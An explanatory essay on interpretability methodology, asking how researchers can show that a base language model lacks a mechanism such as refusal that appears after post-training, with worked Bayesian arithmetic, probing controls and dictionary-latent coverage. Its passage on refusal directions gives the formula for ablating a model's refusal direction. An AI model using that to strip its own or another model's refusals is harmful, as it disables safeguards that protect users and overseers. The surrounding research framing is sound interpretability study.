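# How to establish that a base language model lacks a mechanism found after fine-tuning

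## What does it mean to say that a base model lacks a mechanism?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, a series of shorter stages that turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

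A mechanism is a set of connected internal parts that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers sometimes find one in a post-trained model and report that the base model did not have it. This is a novelty claim, meaning a claim that post-training created the mechanism. The alternative is a reuse claim, that post-training strengthened, redirected or exposed something the base model already had. Many researchers expect reuse at the outset. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, traces this expectation to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023). According to that hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly sets the format and style of its answers.

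Neither claim is testable until "the base model lacks the mechanism" has a definite meaning, and the phrase has at least four.

### Base models and post-training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the two phases. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the base model in three steps: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens that extend the model to long documents. The reasoning version then goes through three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and a reward makes the successful ones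 more likely. The team published checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from throughout training, so anyone can look for a mechanism before and after each stage.

The midtraining data include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so a base model may have been trained on many exchanges between a user and an assistant. "Base model" here means the model before any post-training, whatever its earlier training data contained. A mechanism that midtraining produced therefore counts as part of the base model.

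### Activations, directions and interventions

A model processes text in layers, usually several dozen. At every token position, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. A position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. The model starts its answer from the last position in the prompt, so information about a request in the prompt has to reach that position.

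One can treat such a list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space: the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a simple way of finding one. They averaged a chat model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, averaged them again over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

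r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The resulting vector supports two kinds of experiment. Adding r to the activations x, so that x becomes x + r, makes it a steering vector, which is any vector that researchers add in order to change behaviour. Ablation goes the other way and removes a component to see what depends on it. For a direction, with r̂ standing for r rescaled to length one, the operation is

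x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

which deletes whatever part of x lies along r̂ and leaves the rest alone.

Probes and dictionaries describe a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover a fact about the input from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A dictionary is a set of directions, usually learned by a network called a sparse autoencoder, into which researchers decompose activations without choosing the concepts beforehand. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction and its own level of activity on each input. Activation patching is an intervention that involves copying activations from one run or model into another and measuring how the output changes. Probes and dictionaries give evidence about what the activations contain, while steering, ablation and patching give evidence about how the model uses that information.

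### Four ways of lacking one mechanism

A schematic refusal mechanism might have three parts. One part detects that a request is harmful, a connection passes that signal on, and a last part produces a refusal. These parts are less clearly separated in real models, but there is some support for the split between detecting and refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al.) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions.

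The detector's output is a representation, a pattern in the activations that carries a piece of information. The connections through which that pattern affects later computation and output are its readout. Let h be the strength of the harm signal and w the strength of the readout. Let s be the push of anything that opposes refusing, and let g be 1 when the prompt has the form that sets the mechanism going and 0 when it does not. Suppose the model refuses whenever

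g × w × h − s > 1

and suppose that in the fine-tuned model a harmful request gives g = 1, w = 2, h = 1 and s = 0. The score is 2, and the model refuses. A base model that never refuses could differ from it in any of these ways:

| How the base model differs | Values on a harmful request | Score | What the base model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representation is missing | h = 0 | 0 | A part: the harm signal |
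| The representation has no readout | h = 1, w = 0 | 0 | A part: the connection |
| The readout is weak | h = 1, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | Strength in a connection it has |
| The mechanism is suppressed | h = 1, w = 2, s = 1.5 | 0.5 | Freedom from an opposing push |
| The mechanism is never triggered | h = 1, w = 2, g = 0 | 0 | The right input |

The last two rows are variants of one case, in which the whole mechanism exists but stays idle. "The base model lacks it" is true in every row if "it" means the refusals, but only in the rows where the harm signal or the connection is missing if "it" means a part of the mechanism. The base model answers the harmful request in every row, so its behaviour cannot show which row applies.

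The most sweeping of these possibilities is that the representation is missing, meaning that nothing in the activations, at any layer or position, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This would be surprising for broad concepts that people often write about. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 25 checkpoints of Olmo 3, some from pretraining and some from post-training, and the probes separated moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint.

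A representation without a readout is more plausible. Nearly any change to a network's activations changes the output a little, so in practice "no readout" means that the representation's effect on the output can't be distinguished from chance. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. By step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study, a probe could recover the target variable almost perfectly at every size. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations had an effect on the answers that was indistinguishable from that of adding random directions of the same length.

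This shows that a direction can reveal information in a model even if intervening on that direction doesn't change the model's behaviour. It does not show that the models did not use the information. The largest model's own answers improved from 0.524 to 0.909 over pretraining, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end, the variable must therefore have reached the output by some route, presumably one that Xun's single direction missed. The case for a missing readout is stronger at the early checkpoints, where the answers were near chance too.

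Laubrock's work on negated statements includes a weak readout and a case that fits the scheme badly. The models had to judge sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock scored both probes and answers by sensitivity, on which 0 is chance, negative values mean that false statements looked truer than true ones, and 4.54 was the maximum. The probes reached the maximum in all six base models. The answers of the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models also reached it, so post-training could not improve them on this measure. The answers of the OLMo 2 base model scored only 0.80, and supervised fine-tuning raised them to 3.36.

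In a third family, Apertus, the base model's answers scored −0.88, which is worse than guessing, whereas an absent or faint readout would give chance. Laubrock's evidence suggests that the answers followed whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not", though whether they did so item by item remains untested. If so, the base model lacked a readout from the truth of negated statements but had a working readout from a related representation, which fine-tuning redirected, taking the score to 4.54.

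OLMo 2 is more complicated than the scores suggest. Laubrock patched activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 of 32, only at the tokens of the statement, and left the base model's later layers unchanged. That alone transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could evidently use a better representation of the statement well, but its lower layers did not supply one. A probe at the end of the prompt would not have revealed this. Whether the fault lies in the representation or the readout depends on the layer and position chosen as the boundary between them, so a claim about either should include that boundary.

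That leaves the mechanism that is complete but idle. Something may oppose it, or the researcher's prompts may never set it going. A base model that receives a bare question may treat it as the opening of a list of questions, and a mechanism for answering users would then have no occasion to act. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give reasons to take rare behaviour seriously. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. At the optimum, the log-odds between two answers a and b are

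log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (reward of a − reward of b) / β

Suppose a base model refuses once in a thousand tries, so its log-odds of refusing are about −6.9. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1 for refusing over everything else, training adds 10 to the log-odds, which raises the refusal rate to about 96%. A researcher who sampled the base model twenty times would probably have seen no refusals and might conclude that training created them.

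Li and Liu would call this elicitation. They reserve "creation" for training that extends the set of behaviours a model can practically produce. Their distinction concerns outputs, not whether the parts of the mechanism were already present. We would expect occasional refusals from an idle mechanism that a few samples happen to trigger, and equally from a weak readout. A base model might even refuse now and then just because refusals occur in its training text, without any connection to harm. Post-training could then build that connection from nothing, and the behaviour would still count as elicited by Li and Liu's criterion, although part of the mechanism was new.

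### Why a mechanism is more than a representation

According to a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports as widely adopted, a mechanism consists of parts that act and affect one another, in an arrangement that accounts for the behaviour to be explained. The entry treats this organisation as what distinguishes a mechanism from a mere aggregate, because it lets the parts do something together that none of them could do alone. A harm signal and a stock of refusal phrases that sit unconnected in the same network are an aggregate in this sense. Finding the harm signal in a base model therefore shows that the signal is not new, but the refusal mechanism could still be.

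Philosophers often use the word "representation" more strictly than machine-learning researchers do. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink to somebody using the map to find a street.

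Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary. If they are, a harm signal that the model doesn't use is not a representation, and we can't distinguish a missing representation from a missing readout. Most disputes about novelty depend on that distinction, so "representation" here has the weaker sense of a pattern that carries information, whether or not the model uses it.

### New connections between old parts

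Suppose a base model already has a harm signal and a refusal response, and post-training connects them. Researchers could truthfully say either that no refusal mechanism existed before the connection or that post-training reused what was already there, so they may disagree about whether the mechanism is new even if they agree about every measurement.

Reblitz-Richardson calls the refusal gate in Olmo 3 "a fresh post-training construction" because its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the closest direction in the base model (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). But the gate takes its input from a harm signal, which is part of the moral content that the model had largely learned in pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) likewise found that the direction for truthfulness carries over from base models while the direction for refusal differs. The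 angles alone are weak evidence of whether a mechanism is new, because cosine similarity measures geometry and not computation, and a representation can rotate while the algorithm stays the same (*Beyond Fixed Directions*, 2026).

A training experiment by Laubrock shows the ambiguity more clearly because it controls what is added in training. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as written by a human or an AI. On newspaper articles from a different AI writer, the sensitivity of the model's answers was 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. Probes recovered authorship about equally well before and after fine-tuning. The base model therefore already contained the authorship information, and fine-tuning on correct labels made the model's answers depend on it. Describing post-training as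 either creating or exposing an ability to judge authorship leaves out one of these facts.

Whether a base model lacks a mechanism also depends on the level of detail at which mechanisms are described. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. For instance, the number of latents in a dictionary depends on the experimenter's settings. Almost any fine-tuning produces something new at the level of single weights, but hardly any does at the level of "can process language". Better interpretability tools seem unlikely to remove the need to choose a level, so the sensible response is to state which one is being used.

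From here on, every claim of absence specifies the part said to be absent and, where it matters, the layers and positions. For example, "the base model lacks a refusal mechanism" becomes "in the base model, the harm signal at the end of the request has no more effect on refusal than a random direction does". Finding a harm signal in the base model would not refute this narrower claim, but showing that amplifying the signal makes the base model refuse would.

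## Why is absence harder to show than presence?

One good experiment could show that a base model's harm signal has a special effect on refusal, if amplifying the signal produced refusals and adding random directions did not. If the experiment found no such effect, the signal might still affect refusal at a layer nobody tried, or only on prompts of a certain form, so no single experiment could establish that the effect is absent.

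### When a failed search counts as evidence

"The base model has a refusal mechanism" is an existential statement, which is true if such a mechanism exists anywhere in the model. Its denial is a universal statement that covers every prompt, direction, layer and method. The philosopher Karl Popper emphasized this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with the statement "unicorns exist". Capturing one unicorn would prove the statement, but nobody can definitively refute it, because failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

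Failed searches still provide some evidence of absence. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2009) used the law of likelihood to examine the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For example, if finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would support a common ancestor, then failing to find one must count against a common ancestor, at least slightly.

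How strongly a failed search counts as evidence of absence depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that if two species shared a common ancestor, there was a 1% chance that an intermediate form would fossilise and be found, and that otherwise there was no chance. Finding the fossil would settle the question, but an empty search has probability 0.99 if there was a common ancestor and 1 if there wasn't, so it is only very weak evidence against one. Likewise, failing to find a mechanism in a base model is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found the mechanism had it been there. That probability is the test's sensitivity.

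### The arithmetic of a null result

A null result is weak evidence of absence if the test was unlikely to detect the effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. If the difference they were looking for had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. At the usual significance threshold, it would have had about the same chance if there were no difference, so the null result gave almost no evidence about whether the difference existed.

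Bayes' theorem puts a number on this. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the mechanism is absent, and let s be the sensitivity. Assume for the moment that the test never gives a false positive. A null result can then come about because the mechanism is absent, with probability p, or because it is present and the test missed it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). So

P(absent | null result) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

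A researcher who leans towards reuse might set p = 0.3. With s = 0.6, the probability of absence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 0.52. Absence is then only slightly more likely than presence, even though the test finds the mechanism more often than not when it is present. With s = 0.95, the probability of absence rises to 0.90.

Now suppose the test with s = 0.6 detects the mechanism, and suppose it has a false-positive rate f of 2%. Then

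P(present | detection) = (1 − p)s / ((1 − p)s + pf) = 0.42 / 0.426

which is about 0.99. Part of the contrast comes from the starting point, since presence was the favourite. But starting from even odds, a detection still gives 0.97 for presence, while a null result gives only 0.71 for absence. The error rates account for this. A detection multiplies the odds of presence by s/f, which is 30, whereas a null result multiplies the odds of absence by about 1/(1 − s), which is 2.5. For one null result to make absence as probable as the detection made presence, again starting from p = 0.3, the test would need a sensitivity of about 99.4%.

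In practice, a test's false alarms are easier to control than its misses. A researcher can generate a thousand random directions in seconds and count how often the test responds to them. Counting misses requires examples of hidden mechanisms, which are much harder to find. A test could in principle have very few misses and many false alarms, and it would then show absence more reliably than presence.

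### Tests that fail together

Running several tests gives stronger evidence of absence if their misses are independent. If three such tests each have s = 0.6, all three will miss a mechanism that is present with probability 0.4³, or 0.064, and three null results raise the probability of absence to 0.87. If the three always fail for the same reason, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability of absence stays at 0.52.

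Different methods can easily fail for the same reason. Probing, steering and ablation will all miss a mechanism if the researcher runs them on prompts that never trigger it. They will also tend to miss it if they all look for a single direction and the model spreads the information over several. For instance, further experiments on Xun's single probe direction would presumably have kept missing the route that the trained Pythia models used.

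An intermediate case is probably the most realistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the mechanism is in a form no test can detect, and that otherwise each test has a 75% chance of detecting it, independently of the others. Each test's overall sensitivity is still 0.6.

| Null results from | Chance of missing a mechanism that is present | Probability of absence, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
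| One test, s = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| One test, s = 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Three tests, s = 0.6, independent failures | 0.064 | 0.87 |
| Three tests, s = 0.6, partly shared failures | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Three tests, s = 0.6, identical failures | 0.40 | 0.52 |

When tests fail in partly the same ways, running more of them cannot raise the probability that the mechanism is absent above 0.68, because more tests don't shrink the 20% blind spot they share. After the third null result, a test with a different weakness would be more useful than a fourth test of the same sort.

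Ablation and steering are a reasonable pair of tests because they can fail for different reasons. Removing a component may leave behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the known failures of causal methods. A steering vector may still have an effect despite these backup pathways, but steering can fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen strength.

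### Why sensitivity has to come from positive controls

All of these figures depend on s, and a researcher can't estimate s from a null result. That requires running the test on positive controls, which are cases where the mechanism is known to be present, and counting how often the test finds it.

The post-trained model is the obvious control, and a test that fails to detect the mechanism there is useless. But passing is limited evidence that the test would detect the mechanism in a base model, because researchers found the mechanism in the post-trained model, often while developing the test, and it is likely to be strongest there. A test could detect a readout of strength 2, as in the schematic fine-tuned model, every time and one of strength 0.5 hardly ever. Any sensitivity figure therefore applies only to mechanisms of a certain strength and form, so the controls should resemble what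 a base model might plausibly contain. Researchers could make such controls by training a weak version of the mechanism into copies of the base model, or by blending the weights of the base and post-trained models, provided the behaviour fades gradually as the blend moves toward the base model.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) checked dictionary latents that seemed to belong only to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by measuring how well each one explained the base model's activations. They took the same measurements on latents that both models share, which should score high if the measure works. In one type of dictionary, many of the supposedly chat-only latents scored in the same range as the shared ones. Without the shared latents for comparison, it would have been hard to tell which scores were high.

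The number of controls also matters. If a test finds the mechanism in ten controls out of ten, its sensitivity could still be as low as 0.74, at 95% confidence. At that sensitivity, a null result raises the probability of absence from 0.3 to only 0.62. Supporting a sensitivity of at least 0.95 takes 59 successes out of 59. Few researchers will want to build that many controls for one claim, and a looser estimate is much better than none, but the conclusion should reflect the uncertainty in the sensitivity.

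### Searches that find a mechanism in any network

A researcher who worries about missing a mechanism will widen the search, which raises the false-positive rate. Suppose someone repeats the test at each of 32 layers and counts a hit at any layer as a detection. If each layer has a 2% false-positive rate and the layers are treated as independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 48%. Even if the wider search raises sensitivity to 0.9, the probability that the mechanism is present after a detection is 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the narrower test. A stricter threshold at each layer would fix this but somewhat reduce sensitivity.

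It is harder to correct for a tool's flexibility than for its repeated use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on tags assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary, which a probe can predict only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0, compared with 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, although the two were almost equally accurate on the real tags. On a second task, identifying the word on which each word grammatically depends, the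 probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on random assignments than on real grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted the real tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. A probe could likewise score higher on a post-trained model than on its base model for a reason unrelated to the mechanism.

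Control tasks have their own weakness, because they assume that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, even though another of its analyses indicated that the method was the most selective of those compared. Each random tag depends on which word it is assigned to, and activations carry that information, so the representation may account for some of the accuracy. Equal performance on real and random labels still counts against a probe, but a control has to test for the specific shortcut the researcher is worried about. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a given internal state will succeed. Success varies with the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so a probe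 could do well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it.

Other methods also return results from networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "significant" brain activity because they had left out a standard correction for testing many locations at once. In interpretability, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on such models and in many settings got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

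One might hope that causal experiments are immune, since they change the network and watch what happens. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that they are not. They studied a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces two people, then one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm keeps an internal note of the order in which the names appear. To look for that note, the researcher trains an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that translates activations h into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the note. The researcher then runs the network on two sentences, overwrites those few coordinates in one run with their values from the other, and translates back:

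h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates replaced)

If the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, that counts as a success, and training adjusts φ to maximize the number of successes.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. In their experiments, they used a sufficiently complex φ to match the algorithm to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and got 100% success. The map had evidently learned the task itself, using the network only as input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes more generally that if the map is unrestricted, every network implements every algorithm.

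A critic of a novelty claim could therefore use a flexible enough map to "find" any post-trained mechanism in the base model, and could find it just as well in the same network before pretraining. In the formula, s and f are then both close to 1, so a detection barely changes the odds.

Two results in the same work suggest how to tell a real match from a spurious one. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during pretraining, whereas complex maps succeeded at every stage. The learned non-linear map also did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

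Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but it isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. It then looked for that rule in a Pythia model, using a rotation of the activations followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. Swapping the supposed gender variable changed the number of the verb, as though the model followed the rule. This happened because the model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and an unrelated direction that pushes verbs towards singular or plural, and the map had linked the two.

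A map of this kind also seemed to locate a more plausible mechanism, the step in two-digit addition where Llama 3.1 8B carries a one. But ablating the two dimensions found this way lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The team concedes that other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is strong evidence against the supposed mechanism but not proof.

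This is a serious problem for claims that fine-tuning reused a connection from the base model. If the base model has a harm signal and can separately produce refusals, the map could link the two itself. The intervention would then work, and the researcher would credit the base model with a connection that the map had supplied. A nonsense mechanism built from similar parts makes a good negative control. If the search finds "mentions food, therefore refuse" in the base model as easily as "is harmful, therefore refuse", then finding the second is no evidence that the model had it.

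### Fixing the search in advance

A claim of absence has to state the limits of the search, because a narrow search can miss a mechanism and an unlimited one can seem to find it whether or not it is there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers declare which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will accept and how they will measure error. It also recommends comparing the result with explicit alternatives, such as a network with randomised weights or a partly trained checkpoint. For a claim of absence, the declaration would list the prompts, layers and token positions searched, the class of directions or maps considered, and the smallest effect that would count as a detection.

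Declaring the limits of the search in advance removes the temptation to change them in response to the results. Otherwise, a researcher can widen the search after each failure until it eventually gives a positive result, or narrow it after each positive result until it eventually gives a null one.

The resulting conclusion is more modest. For example, the claim "No single direction at layers 10 to 20 of the base model raises refusal on these 500 prompts by more than five percentage points" does not cover other layers or information encoded non-linearly. But researchers can measure how often the search behind this claim misses planted mechanisms and how often it detects nonsense ones, and others can extend the search elsewhere. They can do neither with the broader claim "The base model has no refusal mechanism."

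### Do open weights make absence checkable?

Popper's asymmetry concerns statements with no limits in space or time, such as the claim that no unicorns exist anywhere in the universe. A base model with public weights is finite and fully preserved, and a researcher can repeat any run exactly and change any weight or activation. One could reasonably object that a mechanism's absence from the model is therefore checkable in principle, and that the difficulty is only a matter of effort.

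Open weights allow a complete check of a narrow claim about given prompts, layers and directions, with no sampling error. They also make good positive controls possible. A researcher with the weights can, roughly speaking, plant a known number of mechanisms in a model and count how many a search finds, which a palaeontologist can't do with intermediate species in the Jurassic.

The objection is weaker for broader claims. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts, a finite number but far too many to test. More importantly, full access to the weights doesn't settle which computation they carry out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies that searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. The researchers had complete data but still lacked a principled way to decide which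 explanations should count, and neither access nor effort supplies one.

### Does the published record overstate reuse?

If presence is easier to demonstrate than absence, the literature may overstate how often fine-tuning reuses mechanisms from the base model. Researchers can report a mechanism they find in a base model, but a failure to find one is ambiguous, so they may well leave it unpublished.

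Selective publication could have a large effect. Imagine 100 mechanisms, half of them new and half already in the base model, and a test that detects 60% of the mechanisms that are present (s = 0.6) and falsely detects 2% of those that are absent (f = 0.02). The test will report about 31 mechanisms in the base model, including one false alarm, and give null results for the other 69. If researchers publish every detection as a case of reuse and one null result in ten as a case of novelty, the literature will contain 31 cases of reuse and about 7 of novelty. A reader who tallied the papers would conclude that post-training reuses existing mechanisms 82% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

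Counting significant and non-significant results can mislead even when every result is published. Altman and Bland cite a review of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five had statistically significant results, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Counting the trials for and against would have suggested that the drugs did nothing.

The objection is plausible, and it fits Minder and colleagues' judgement that conclusive evidence for the reuse view "remains elusive". But there is also pressure in the other direction, because a newly created mechanism makes a more striking paper than a reused one. The chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues re-examined had been interpreted as concepts introduced by fine-tuning, but many of them also existed in the base model. Nobody seems to have counted the unpublished null results, so we can only guess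 at the size of the bias, and even its direction.

The objection can legitimately change p, the prior probability that the mechanism is absent. It doesn't support any particular novelty claim, but it is a reason not to start from a strong presumption of reuse. If a researcher raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 because of it, a null result from a test with sensitivity s = 0.6 implies a 71% probability of absence instead of 52%. With s = 0.95, the same change in p raises that probability only from 90% to 95%. Researchers who disagree about how common reuse is can therefore still nearly agree about a particular mechanism, if someone has measured the test's sensitivity and found it high.

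## Does a missing dictionary latent show a missing concept?

Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on a base model and another on its post-trained version, and only the second dictionary has a latent that is active on harmful requests. This difference doesn't show that post-training introduced the concept. Large models seem to have many more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so many concepts that a model represents will have no latent of their own.

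### How training allocates latents

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number f for each latent, which is zero for most latents on any given token. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction d by its number and adds the results to a constant c, which gives a reconstruction of the original activations:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction has length one. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of text:

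loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, which keeps the number of active latents small. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k most active latents on each token. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so a concept gets a latent only if giving it one lowers the average loss.

It is easy to calculate the reduction for one concept considered alone. Suppose the concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector of length m to the activations. Without a latent, each occurrence costs m². With one, the best level of activity is m − λ/2, and the average loss falls by

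saving = p(m − λ/2)²

provided that m is greater than λ/2. A weaker concept gets no latent, however common it is. If all concepts are equally strong, only frequency matters, and the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach the same conclusion in the simplest version of their model.

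Differences in concept strength can undermine novelty claims even if both dictionaries use the same text. Let λ = 1, and suppose a concept has strength 1 in the base model and 4 in the post-trained model. A latent for it saves 0.25p in the base model and 12.25p in the post-trained model, which is 49 times as much. The base model's dictionary could therefore easily lack the latent even if post-training only amplified the concept.

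### The missing London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized chat model. The largest had about 34 million latents. To check whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

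Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in its largest dictionary. Since the model could list the others too, the gap was due to the dictionary, or perhaps to the choice of layer. The dictionary's sensitivity for concepts like these was about 0.6, so a missing latent is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

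Templeton and colleagues then studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept's frequency was a good predictor. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million alive, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

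### The same concept in two kinds of text

This rule can make a concept look new when it isn't. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens of chat but once in 100 million tokens of web text, and two dictionaries each have a million alive latents. The threshold for both is roughly one occurrence per million tokens.

| Training text | Frequency of the concept | Compared with the threshold | Likely result |
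|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times more frequent | A latent |
| Web text | 1 in 100 million | 100 times less frequent | No latent |

A researcher who trains the post-trained model's dictionary on chat and the base model's dictionary on web text will probably find a latent for the concept only in the post-trained model, even if both models represent the concept equally well. If the training texts were swapped, post-training would seem to have erased the concept. The web-text dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents to have an even chance of including the concept, or nearly 290 million latents in total if 65% of them died.

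The example assumes that whether a concept gets a latent depends on its frequency in the dictionary's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not confirm this, because their text closely resembled the model's pretraining data. A frequent concept may get a latent because the model itself learned it better.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, provide evidence that a dictionary's training text affects which latents it has, even when the underlying model is the same. They took a dictionary with 16,384 latents for the small open model Gemma 2B and continued training one version on a full web corpus and another on passages from that corpus retrieved for their similarity to physics papers. The physics version had latents for a significantly higher proportion of the rare tokens in physics papers. Tokens are only a rough proxy for concepts, but we would expect this result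 if matching the training text to a subject helps a dictionary capture that subject's concepts.

Researchers often use dictionaries on text unlike the text the dictionaries were trained on. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary of 2.1 million latents that was trained on the base model of GPT-4o with 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied to chats with post-trained versions. The concept in the example would occur about 1,360 times in that much web text but would still be almost 50 times too rare to reach the threshold. This would be a serious objection to a claim based on a latent that the dictionary lacks, though not to conclusions about the latents it has.

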